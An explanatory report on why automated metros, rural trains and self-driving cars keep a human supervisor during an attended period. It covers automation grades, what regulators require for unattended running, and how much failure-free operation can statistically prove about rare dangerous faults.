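# Why automated trains and road vehicles keep a human supervisor before running unattended

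## Grades of automation and the attended period

Automated trains, cars and trucks control their own speed and braking, and the road vehicles also steer themselves. Many carry a staff member for months or years before they run with nobody from the operating company on board. That person does little or no driving, but notices when the automation goes wrong and corrects it. Anyone who does this job, on board or remotely, is a supervisor.

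In a recent example, the metro company in Chennai, southern India, opened 14.64 kilometres of line on 11 October 2026 with signalling that its supplier, Hitachi Rail, intends to run driverless trains as little as 90 seconds apart. For now, trains come every 10 to 15 minutes, and each was to start out with two operators on board, according to EconoTimes' *Chennai Metro Opens Phase II Section With 90-Second Headway Capability* (2026). EconoTimes took the staffing plan from the trade outlet ETInfra, which got it from an unnamed official before the opening. By that account, the company aims to run trains unattended from mid-2027, once it has validated 120 test cases and applied for a certificate from the metro safety commissioner. Until then, the operators have little to do but watch the track whenever the automation is driving.

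### Train protection and train operation

Such a train depends on two separate systems. One is automatic train protection, the safety system, which keeps trains apart and within speed limits whether a person or a computer is driving. It applies the brakes if a train goes too fast or too far.

Automatic train operation replaces the driver's manual control of the train. As the train nears a station, the on-board computer uses a beacon on the track to calculate a braking curve, then corrects the curve at later beacons so that the train stops in the right spot. The computer checks that the brakes are on and that the doors line up with the platform, opens the doors, and closes them after a set time. Once a circuit confirms that the doors are shut, the computer starts the train again. It does all of this within the limits that the protection system sets.

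Engineers usually treat train protection as the part that safety depends on, since it should intervene when the driving system makes an error. This is mostly right, but a fault in the driving equipment can still cause an accident. In October 1993, an automated train in Osaka ran past the end of its line into the buffers, injuring more than 200 people, probably because faulty relays in the driving equipment failed to pass on the command to brake.

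The distinction mattered in Washington, where nine people died in 2009 when two Metro trains collided near Fort Totten station. Federal investigators blamed poor maintenance of the signalling that keeps trains apart, which is part of the protection system. In Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), an Associated Press report, Metro's chief executive Randy Clarke points out that the fault had nothing to do with the system that drives the trains. Metro still switched off automatic driving after the crash, and restored it only in 2024 and 2025. Its trains have always carried operators, so having a person on board did not guarantee that this kind of failure would be caught. If the signalling doesn't detect the train ahead, the operator may not know about it until it comes into sight, and by then it may be too close to stop.

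### From GoA0 to GoA4

Railways describe how much a train does for itself with a grade of automation, or GoA. The international standard for automated urban railways, IEC 62267, defines the grades by listing the basic functions of running a train and stating who is responsible for each. Britain's rail regulator reproduces the list in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). In condensed form it looks like this:

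| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff (but see below) | System | System |
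| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Doors, gaps at the platform and between cars, safe starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, monitoring their condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting fire and derailment, handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

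At GoA0, a driver drives on sight, as on a street tram. At GoA1, a driver still drives by hand, with train protection in the background. GoA2 is called semi-automated operation. According to Rail JU, the European Union's rail research body, the train drives and stops itself at this grade, but a driver in the cab starts the automatic driving, checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over when something fails. London's Victoria line works this way.

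The regulator's table appears to contradict Rail JU's description, because it assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff. The table's key partly resolves this by explaining that "staff" marks who is responsible for a task, even if equipment performs it. In practice the machine drives at GoA2, so Rail JU's description is the better guide.

At GoA3, the system becomes responsible for avoiding collisions with obstacles and people, so nobody on the train has to watch the line. An attendant, a member of staff who does not normally drive, still travels on board, may work the doors and can take control in an emergency. At GoA4, the system takes over the remaining functions, though control-centre staff can share or hold responsibility for emergencies. A GoA4 railway therefore still has people who deal with fires and evacuations, but they do not have to be on the train. The railway may also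 choose to put a steward on board to help passengers, although the train can run without one.

A line can also run at a lower grade than its equipment allows. The Docklands Light Railway in east London opened in 1987 without drivers in normal service, and the Office of Rail and Road notes that it was technically capable of running unattended. Nearly forty years later, it still runs at GoA3. The Glasgow Subway, a 19th-century system whose trains were driven manually for most of its history, has acquired new trains, automated signalling and platform barriers in an upgrade intended to make it capable of running unattended.

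### Japan's GoA2.5

Japan has added a grade that appears in neither the international standard nor its Japanese version. It did so because of a shortage of drivers, which is worst on rural railways. Japan's existing driverless lines are fully separated from roads and have screens along their platforms, and a rural railway with level crossings cannot afford to rebuild itself to match. Between 2018 and 2022, a panel of academics, railway companies and officials looked for a cheaper approach. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ* (2022) summarises the panel's findings.

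Under GoA2.5 the equipment does all the driving, and a member of staff who is not licensed to drive sits at the front of the train. This person must always make an emergency stop on seeing something wrong ahead and lead passengers off the train in an emergency. Depending on how capable the rest of the system is, they may also work the doors, check that it is safe to depart, and stop the train on hearing an odd noise or feeling an unusual jolt. JR Kyushu now runs its Kashii Line on this model.

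A driver normally both watches and drives, but under GoA2.5 the person at the front only watches and can stop the train. This works on a railway because stopping is nearly always safe, so a supervisor with only a stop button can still prevent a good deal of harm. However, a train that stops in a tunnel or on a bridge may be hard to evacuate. For one of its designs, the panel proposed that the person at the front, on instructions from the control room, enter a command to restart the train and move it somewhere better.

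### The equivalents on the road

Road vehicles have a separate scale, set by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its levels are 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the vehicle steers and controls its speed while a human supervises it constantly and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must respond when the system signals that it needs help. A Level 4 vehicle must handle its own failures, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its maker allows it to drive itself. A Level 5 vehicle is not limited to an operating domain.

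The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, so a robotaxi on test can count as Level 4 even with a safety driver at the wheel who must take control if it errs. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, puts the number of such cars on trial in London at a couple of dozen. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, overtook one that had got stuck in a one-way street because its system failed to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. A remote operator watches or helps the vehicle over a data link.

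In both a consumer car with Level 2 assistance and a robotaxi on test, software drives while a human watches. The consumer system is incomplete by design, so the owner has to supervise it on every trip for as long as the car lasts. The robotaxi company wants to remove the safety driver, and uses one to keep the public safe while it finds out whether the car can drive unsupervised. The safety driver is also at work, on a shift and with instructions, whereas the owner of the consumer car may well have bought the system in order to relax.

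Both arrangements assume that the tasks left to the human make up a job that a person can do. Canellas and Haga (2020) reject this assumption in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They argue that the SAE levels describe what the automation does and assign the remaining tasks to the human, with no check on whether a person can do the resulting job. They are writing about cars, and Level 2 in particular, but the railway table has the same form. At GoA2, the driver starts the train and then watches a track that is almost always clear. Train protection will usually stop the train before it reaches another one. A safety driver has no comparably strong safeguard, so more depends on that person's attention.

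This attention can fail through the vigilance decrement, in which a person gets worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. It can also fail through automation complacency, in which a person checks a machine less than its actual reliability warrants because it has worked well so far. Either can delay or prevent a takeover, in which control passes from the automation to a person.

### Why the person stays on board

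The attended period is the time when a vehicle designed to run without staff still carries a person as a safeguard. Chennai's metro is in this period now, as is a robotaxi with a safety driver. The Victoria line's trains and Level 2 cars are not, because they are designed to need a driver.

The attended period is named for one of its purposes, which is to safeguard an unproven system. Tests and simulations may have missed a problem, and a person on board has some chance of catching it before it hurts anyone. The person is no longer needed for this purpose once the operator and the regulator have seen enough evidence. In Chennai, that evidence is the 120 test cases and the certificate.

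A person may also be there to do tasks that nobody has automated yet. Bengaluru, another Indian city, plans trials of fully automated trains on its Yellow Line in the first half of 2028 and on its Pink Line in the second half. NYOOOZ's *Bengaluru’s Pink and Yellow metro lines target driverless service in 2028* (2026) reports that before passengers can ride without an operator on board, the metro company needs software for unattended running, which it expects by December 2027, and platform screen doors along the whole corridor. These barriers at the platform edge open only when a train has stopped in the right place. However well the trains drive in the trials, a person will have to do the work of this equipment until contractors have installed it and shown that it works.

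Reassurance, jobs and law are also reasons to keep an operator on board, though they have little to do with what the train can do. When Delhi's metro company launched automated running on its 59-kilometre Pink Line, it kept an operator on each train "to instil a sense of confidence and assistance", as Railway Gazette reported. In the United States, part of the argument over driverless trains is whether savings on labour would repay the high initial cost. Bengaluru cannot legally remove its operators without clearance from the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety, even if the doors and software are ready.

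These reasons for keeping an operator end at different times, and testing may not be the last to finish. A railway can complete its tests while builders are still fitting screen doors, or have everything in place and keep the operator because passengers are uneasy. The same operator usually serves several purposes, so the company seldom has to state which of them still applies. The length of an attended period is therefore a poor measure of how long it took to show that the automation worked. In Arab News' *India's new 'driverless' metro train keeps driver for now*, an official forecast that operators would stay on Delhi's new Magenta Line for "a year or two" from its opening in 2017. The company completed their staged withdrawal only in May 2025, according to Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Fully Driverless; Pink Line Next in Months*. Those seven years can be attributed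 to doubt about the software only if the other reasons for keeping an operator had already ended.

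## The jobs a person on board does, and what replaces them

A railway that wants to run trains without staff on board has to find another way to do everything its drivers and attendants do now. Automatic train operation does the driving. The rest of the work is mostly checking, noticing problems and helping people, and some of it, such as leading an evacuation, is very rarely needed.

In July 2024 the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, published principles for unattended passenger trains that cover these jobs. The automated railway must achieve an outcome "at least as good" as one with human drivers and signallers, though the regulator sets no numerical threshold. The railway has to make its case in a risk assessment that sets out, for each function of train operation, how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs it. The requirement also covers things that drivers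 do simply by being there, such as noticing a track defect or responding to how passengers behave.

The panel behind Japan's GoA2.5 required an existing line to stay at least as safe as it was before automation, and a new line to match the safety of lines that are equally well separated from their surroundings, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism. For ordinary lines with nobody at the front of the train, the panel considered the combined effect of all the safety measures, so a good fence could make up for a limited sensor.

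### Starting the train and closing the doors

A driver with a green signal still checks the doors, the platform and the track before moving off. For an unattended train, the Office of Rail and Road treats permission from the signalling as only one of several conditions for moving. The on-board computer must also confirm that it is safe to move, and the train stays where it is if that message is missing. A train entering service must have no active emergency alarm, no unresolved maintenance restriction and no outside door open or unlocked. If a train has stopped between stations and cannot confirm within a set time that it is safe to move, the control room treats it as a failed train and starts to recover it.

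If something blocks the doors as they close, they must open again. After a set number of failed attempts to close, they stay open and a controller gets an alarm. An authorised person then has to find the cause, deal with it, and record the cause and what they did about it before the train can leave. Nobody can send the train off with a door still blocked, even from the control room.

Someone may have fallen into the gap between the train and the platform even if the train's doors are closed. On a platform without barriers, sensors must check the entire length of the gap and the track ahead for as long as any part of the train is alongside. Platform screen doors make this much easier, because the sensors then have to cover only the track ahead and the space between the train and the barrier. If the sensors detect something while the train is pulling out, the train must make an emergency stop.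 The next train cannot enter the platform until a competent person has found out what happened and reset the system.

The regulator does not require platform screen doors, and one of the Japanese panel's model lines has none. A railway without them has to do the same job with sensors along every platform.

### Watching the line ahead

The Office of Rail and Road requires an unattended train to detect obstacles in its path and brake for them, but only where safety demands it and as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator of a metro that runs entirely in tunnels could therefore argue that walls and platform screen doors already keep the track clear. After stopping for an obstacle, a driver could often see from the cab what caused the stop and whether it was safe to continue. An unattended train must wait until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how staff resolved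 it, and that it is safe to continue.

Faster trains also need sensors with a longer range, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The distance is v²/2a, where v is the train's speed and a is its deceleration. At a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train stops from 40 km/h in about 62 metres and from 120 km/h in about 556 metres, nine times as far. The Japanese panel limited trains to about 40 km/h on one of its model lines, which has level crossings and nobody at the front of the train, so that they could stop within the range of their cameras and sensors.

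Drivers also inspect the line just by travelling along it. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the regulator requires a train with a driver, or an unattended train without passengers, to run the full length of the line before unattended trains carry passengers again. After a closure for repairs or maintenance, a train without passengers must run through the section that was shut.

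If the checking train is itself unattended, it must run slowly enough to stop short of anything its sensors detect. The regulator expects this to be slower than normal service speed, so an unattended train at full speed may well detect an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it. For the rest of the day, unattended trains avoid collisions with obstacles mainly because very little can get onto the track.

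A driver would also feel a derailment or slippery rails through the train. An unattended train must detect if its own wheels derail at any time, even in a depot, and brake automatically. It must also alert the controllers, so that they or the system can stop other trains approaching the spot. The regulator is less specific about slippery rails. The system must detect the lack of grip and alert the controllers, but the operator decides what to do next and needs a plan for it, including what to tell passengers.

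### Looking after the passengers

When a fire alarm goes off on an unattended train, the control room gets an alert and the controller's screen shows pictures from the cameras near the alarm. If a passenger sets off an alarm, a train at a platform stays there, and a train that is just leaving stops. A train between stations normally continues to the next suitable place because emergency crews can reach it more easily there. Trains must keep out of any station or tunnel with a known fire unless an authorised person decides it is safe to go through.

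When no staff are on board, the control room has to speak to passengers. The Office of Rail and Road wants a two-way voice link between the control room and every carriage, including the wheelchair spaces. The train must monitor the link and report a failure in even one carriage as an emergency. The link must also work without traction power and for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last.

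At the end of the line, a person or a system must check thoroughly that the train is empty before it goes to a depot or siding. The regulator doesn't specify how. Staff could do this by walking through the carriages, so a train that runs unattended along its whole route may still need a person for a few minutes at the terminus.

Evacuation is probably the hardest job to replace. The operator needs a plan, with timings, for getting people out anywhere on the network. The plan must work at least as well as having staff on board, in keeping control and in getting people out promptly. Staff coming from a station can't start until they reach the train, and passengers may not wait for them. If someone forces a door open, the train must make an emergency stop and alert the controllers so that other trains can stop, and its electricity supply must be discharged. Some metros keep an attendant or "train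 captain" in the passenger car even on lines that can run unattended, according to Community of Metros' *COMET Preventing Human Failures in Train Operations and the OCC*.

A stalled train may be able to continue in a reduced mode. If it can't, the controllers have to make the track safe for staff to walk to the train. Once the passengers are off, someone can drive the train from a console on board, another train can move it, or a controller may be able to drive it remotely.

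In many of these procedures, a person off the train takes over from the driver. Sensors detect the blocked door or the obstacle, but someone still has to judge the cause and approve the restart.

### What drivers in Helsinki were found to do

A list of functions can miss work that nobody has written down. Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011), in *Hidden roles of the train driver*, looked for such work on the Helsinki metro, which was then due to run without drivers from 2014. They interviewed three drivers, four traffic controllers, and five people who did both jobs. They also rode in the cab with four drivers on ordinary shifts, watching silently on the first run and asking questions after that as the driver worked. They then showed the staff photographs and video of their own work and asked them to explain whatever was still unclear.

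The drivers watched the platform as they came into a station. They had seen the same arrival so often that they noticed anything odd at once, such as a person too close to the edge or a drunk passenger. They also watched the doors in a mirror, which mattered because the doors would not reopen once they were within 10 centimetres of closing and could trap a wrist or an ankle. They knew how the train behaved on freshly greased rails and where the nearest exit was in tunnels with no evacuation walkway beside the track. One participant described a driver who had managed an emergency stop when a truck fell off a bridge onto the line.

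Some of this knowledge was about the automation itself. The newer trains gave a lot of alarms in normal running, and the drivers knew that these were false because they always came at the same places. Without drivers, the alarms would go straight to controllers, who might not know this. Controllers could stop trains unnecessarily by treating every alarm as real, or learn to ignore the alarms and miss a real one. Drivers also told each other about faults when they changed shifts every two hours, and this exchange would end without them.

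The metro gave the researchers its log of incidents, which appears with the rest of the study in Karvonen's doctoral thesis, *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* (2019). Adding up the yearly counts gives these totals for the more relevant entries:

| Incident | Reports, 2006–2010 | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger pulled an emergency handle | 621 | Checked the track and acknowledged the alarm |
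| Technical fault in a train door | 269 | Called maintenance, fixed it if possible |
| Unauthorised person on the track | 205 | Stopped if necessary, told traffic control |
| Passenger kept the doors from closing | 87 | Made an announcement |
| Train would not move under power | 78 | Called maintenance |
| Passenger had a seizure | 34 | Called for help |
| Passenger casualty | 24 | Told traffic control |

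Passengers pulled an emergency handle more than twice a week, and nine times out of ten it was mischief or a child who didn't know better. The driver had to find the cause, and the train was usually moving again within ten minutes. Door faults were the most common faults in the trains themselves, and drivers fixed many of the small ones on the spot. Without a driver on board, even these minor problems would require someone to travel to the train if the control room could not clear them remotely.

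The log counts only what staff reported and omits the times a driver failed to notice something. It is therefore good evidence of how much work a railway has to replace, but weak evidence of how much safety it would lose. Karvonen and colleagues report other limits. The metro company chose the participants, only four drivers took part in the observations, and automation threatened to make the drivers' profession obsolete, although the company had promised not to let anyone go. The threat to their jobs is more likely to have influenced the drivers' opinions of automation than the researchers' observations in the cab. The researchers also say that serious metro accidents are too rare to show whether automation would make the metro safer or less safe.

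They mainly recommended deciding who or what would take over each of these roles before removing the driver, and they expected Helsinki to need more staff in stations and on trains to supervise and guide people. The most serious gap they found was in obstacle detection. Helsinki planned to do without intrusion detection because of the harsh weather, so a train would have run into whatever was on the track. The metro runs partly outdoors and had recorded about 40 people a year on the rails, which makes that plan hard to reconcile with the test that the British regulator later adopted.

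Helsinki's metro did not go driverless in 2014. In 2022, *Metro capacity and reliability improvement*, by Metropolitan City Area Transport (Kaupunkiliikenne), set out a mandate for a new automatic train control system. The company's recruitment page, *Become a driver*, still offers paid training to new metro drivers.

### Why closed metros go first

Many of the hazards a driver watches for on open track do not exist on a closed metro. Trains in a tunnel or on a viaduct meet no cars, and screen doors keep passengers off the track, so no machine is needed to recognise these hazards. Japan's existing driverless lines have these features because their builders planned for automation from the start, whereas ordinary railways were designed for trains with drivers.

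The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism shows how much equipment it would take to make up for that. For a line with level crossings, speeds of about 120 km/h and nobody at the front of the train, the panel's example has:

- fences, cameras, and barriers against cars and falling truck loads beside the track
- detectors for rockfalls
- obstacle detectors and emergency buttons at the crossings, with panels to stop people walking from the road onto the rails
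- screen doors or gates on the platforms
- cameras, impact sensors, and derailment and fire detectors on the train

The replacements have to work outdoors in all weather. In September 2026, a false alarm from a rockfall detector stopped trains on part of the Nippo Main Line in southern Japan (TBS NEWS DIG, *JR日豊本線 鹿児島～国分 運転再開*, 2026). Two weeks later, an express hit a dump truck at a level crossing on the same line (TBS NEWS DIG, *JR日豊本線 ２日始発から運転再開の予定 踏切でダンプカーと特急きりしま号が衝突で運転見合わせ*, 2026). A driver can't always prevent such collisions, because a train often can't stop in time even if the driver sees the truck.

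The ministry holds that safety at crossings generally depends on people obeying the law, whether or not the train drives itself, and that railways should adopt measures that are reasonable in cost. This is a fair argument against requiring an automated train to prevent every collision. But the ministry also accepts that railways now do their best to prevent accidents or make them less severe, by sounding the horn, braking and putting up fences. If a new system can't do these things at least as well, the line becomes less safe, even though the road user is still at fault.

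Main-line drivers also have more to do away from the platform. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) maps train operation on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, including safety orders, documentation, shunting and stabling as well as the journey itself. A metro shuttling between two termini has much less of this work to automate.

Another way to cut down the list is to start without passengers, because an empty train has no doors to manage at platforms and nobody to evacuate. JR East, the railway company for eastern Japan, plans to run empty bullet trains unattended over the 5.1 kilometres between Niigata station and its depot from fiscal 2029. Passenger trains on the line will get only GoA2, with a driver, in fiscal 2028, according to Smart Mobility JP's *JR東日本が上越新幹線に自動運転を導入。無人運転「ドライバレス運転」を実現へ*.

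### The Kashii Line

JR Kyushu, which runs railways in southern Japan, operates its Kashii Line near Fukuoka at GoA2.5, with a person without a driver's licence watching the track from the front of the train. The line is 25 kilometres long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to the local news site Fukuoka Now. That is nearly two crossings per kilometre.

The automation builds on the line's existing train protection system, ATS-DK, which locates the train using beacons spaced along the track. JR Kyushu could therefore automate the driving without large new trackside investment, according to a prize citation published by the transport ministry, MLIT. In a system of this type that the ministry's panel described in 2022, the driving computer replaces the driver and keeps the train below the speeds at which the protection system would step in. A train that has just started may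 lack current information because it has not yet passed a beacon. Until it passes one, it follows a fixed speed curve that would let it stop before the station's departure signal.

In the panel's design, the person at the front enters the command to start once the doors are closed and the signal and platform are clear. If the train stops slightly out of position, they can have the computer inch it into place on the control room's instruction. They can also enter a temporary speed limit, but only while the train is stopped. Once it is moving, they make an emergency stop for warning signals or obstacles.

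JR Kyushu tested automatic driving on the whole Kashii Line for three years, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line* (2023). In the demonstration runs, a licensed driver pressed the button to start the train and then sat with a hand on the emergency stop. The company concluded that the system was safe, and regular service with unlicensed staff in the driver's place began on 16 March 2024, according to MLIT. The new role takes less training than a driver's, but each train still needs the same number of staff.

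JR Kyushu has therefore not yet had to replace the hardest parts of the driver's job. A person on board still watches for cars on 46 crossings and would still lead an evacuation. Whether the line is as safe as before depends largely on whether this person, who has fewer distractions than a driver but also much less to do, spots trouble as reliably.

JR Kyushu now plans to extend the system to parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations* reports that drivers will stay on board at first between Mojikō and Kokura and between Kokura and Usa, as on the Kashii Line. On another stretch of the Kagoshima line, the company has tested a system that helps drivers accelerate, slow down and stop at red signals. It eventually wants to run trains with no staff, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu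 Expands Automated Train Initiatives*. It would then need a substitute for the person who watches the crossings.

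## What a period of supervised running can prove

A test like JR Kyushu's three years on the Kashii Line can rule out frequent failures more easily than rare ones. A few months of running will expose a door that jams every week but give almost no information about a signalling fault that would cause a collision once a century.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently from hour to hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without one is then e^(−λn). After a failure-free run of that length, statisticians rule out, with 95% confidence, any λ that would have made the chance of such a run less than 5%. The limit is where e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

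A metro line with 30 trains, each running 18 hours a day, accumulates 30 × 18 × 365 = 197,100 train-hours in a year. If there are no dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/197,100, or about 1.5 in 100,000 per hour, which is three failures a year on this line. A line that averages three dangerous failures a year could therefore just about have a year with none by chance. The true rate may be far lower, but one year of running isn't enough to show that.

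The rule also assumes a constant failure rate and independent runs. A constant failure rate poorly describes parts that wear out, such as a wire on a train in Yokohama that took years to wear through. Independence is doubtful too, because the same trains pass the same signals in the same order every day, so 197,100 train-hours contain much less variety than 197,100 independent hours would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor suspects that test runs are not independent, a longer failure-free record can eventually lower the assessor's confidence in the system, presumably because the assessor comes to think it more likely that the tests were too alike. This does not happen if the assessor thinks that the software may have no faults.

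### Tolerable hazard rates

Railway engineers start from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which they will accept a particular hazard, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. They divide this rate among the functions that guard against the hazard, and each function's share determines its safety integrity level, or SIL, as *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* describes. SIL 4 is the most demanding level. In the European railway standards it corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours, according to the retired engineer Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*

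European law uses similar figures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* covers electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident. If the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, the railway doesn't have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours.

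Under the rule of three, showing a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The metro line above would need about 15,000 years to run that many hours, and about 150 years to show that it met the easier target.

The regulation requires developers to control mistakes in specification, design and manufacture through safety and quality processes suited to the target. The target therefore determines how rigorous those processes must be, and developers do not have to measure in service whether the system meets it.

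### What half a year reveals

In half a year, the same line runs for 98,550 train-hours. The chance that a fault appears at least once in that time is 1 − e^(−98,550/m), where m is the average number of train-hours between appearances.

| Fault appears on average once in | Chance of seeing it in half a year | Expected appearances in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 train-hours | Over 99.9% | 591 |
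| 100,000 train-hours | 63% | 59 |
| 1 million train-hours | 9% | 6 |
| 1 billion train-hours | 0.01% | 0.006 |

The faults in the third row are the most worrying. A fault that appears once in a million hours will probably stay hidden during the half-year, but it will occur on the line about six times in 30 years, on average, if nobody finds it another way.

Supervised running is most useful for the problems in the first row. On the Helsinki metro, staff reported a technical fault in a train door about once a week, so half a year would produce plenty of examples. The same is true of radio links that drop out, equipment from different suppliers that doesn't work together properly, and procedures that confuse staff.

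Metro operators do some of this work before they carry passengers. UITP's *Trial Runs Criteria for Automated Metro Lines* (2015), guidance from the international association of public transport, recommends at least three months of trial running for a new automated line and one to three months for an extension. The suppliers must first finish testing the subsystems and the interfaces between them. The operator's staff then run the timetable as if passengers were on board, practise each fallback mode and rehearse emergencies, some with the emergency services and actors playing passengers. They also measure how much of the planned service runs.

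Rehearsals partly solve the problem of rare events. Staff can stage a fire in a tunnel to find out whether they can evacuate a train there, rather than wait years for a real one. A rehearsal shows how well people and equipment respond to an emergency, but not how often a real one will happen.

### Where confidence in train protection comes from

Dangerous failures of train protection should be far too rare to show up in any trial, so confidence in it has to come mainly from work done beforehand. Engineers analyse the design for ways it could fail dangerously, keep the safety functions simple and separate from everything else, and in some cases prove mathematically that the software meets its specification.

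*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the classic argument about how much failure-free running can prove. It first takes the case of someone who judges a program only by its test record, assuming that the failure rate is constant and the tests resemble real use. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving a million, must have been almost that confident before the test.

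A developer might try to justify such a belief in advance by pointing to a good record with similar products. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too weak. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

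Mathematical proof is stronger, but a proof can contain mistakes. It also applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and cannot account for anything on a real railway that the description leaves out. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem where one had. They concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would help only a little, and that nobody could yet validate ultra-high dependability in complex software.

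IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the standard accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Design analysis and proof are therefore the best reasons to trust train protection, but they don't produce a measured failure rate to compare with one in a billion.

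Railways can now check the result afterwards by pooling the records of many installations. Short added up the running hours of on-board units for the European train control system and of four types of electronic interlocking, which stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. The total was about 710 million equipment-hours, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Short then calculated the accident rate as if there had been one, which gives 1.4 per billion hours.

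That is roughly the 63% upper bound. The rule of three gives a 95% bound of 4.2 per billion. This is still an impressive record, especially as Short left out many systems for lack of data. However, it counts only accidents, and most unsafe failures probably don't cause one. Short knew of two or three such failures from first-hand accounts, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. The total also mixes several products, so a bad one could go unnoticed. None of this evidence was available when the first of these systems entered service.

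### Cars and the 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have no equivalent of train protection to fall back on. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how much testing they would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's robotaxis had driven roughly as far without a safety driver by mid-2026.

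Even safe cars will have some fatal crashes, so 275 million miles is a minimum. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock assume that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the human rate is known and fixed, and that the miles driven are the only evidence. But the human rate changes over time; the American death rate, for example, was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Less serious outcomes need far fewer miles to test. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the vehicles match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. Testing with safety drivers can therefore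 produce useful evidence about ordinary crashes long before it can show anything conclusive about deaths.

The assumption that only miles count is the easiest to challenge, because every company tests its cars in other ways before putting them on the road. But counting those tests reduces the miles needed by less than one might hope. If an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than the target, the fatality-free distance needed for 95% confidence that it meets the target falls from 275 million to 69 million miles, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). It is also hard to see what evidence would justify being 90% sure of such a strong claim.

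### Building confidence in steps

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose a more modest goal. A regulator deciding whether to allow another year of service needs to know how likely an accident is in that year, not the failure rate to nine decimal places. If the year goes well, the record supports a longer or larger service, and the process repeats. Most companies introducing a new vehicle already work roughly this way, and the paper quantifies the approach.

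The method starts with a probability, Pp, that the self-driving function has no fault that could cause an accident. If there is such a fault, nobody knows how often it causes failures. A fault that causes them often would probably have been noticed already, and one that causes them extremely rarely probably won't do so soon. The least favourable failure rate is somewhere in between. Bishop and colleagues use that rate to calculate their result, so it is never too optimistic for a given Pp.

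With a Pp of 92%, a period of running without an accident supports 95% confidence that there will be none in the next five times as much running. For the metro line above, one accident-free year would support that confidence for the next five years with the same 30 trains. This looks far more generous than the rule of three because most of the confidence was there at the start. Someone who is 92% sure that there is no dangerous fault is already at least 92% sure that no such fault will ever cause an accident. The year of running adds three percentage points for the next five years, or about six for the next year alone.

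A growing fleet uses up this margin faster. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a year of running supports confidence in only about the next year and a half, because more vehicles will be running by then. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The period covered by 95% confidence then drops to 10 months. An operator can limit the risk by expanding more slowly. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

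These results depend on several conditions:

- The vehicle and the way it is used must stay the same.
- Past trips must be a fair sample of future ones, so a summer's running is not enough to predict the winter.
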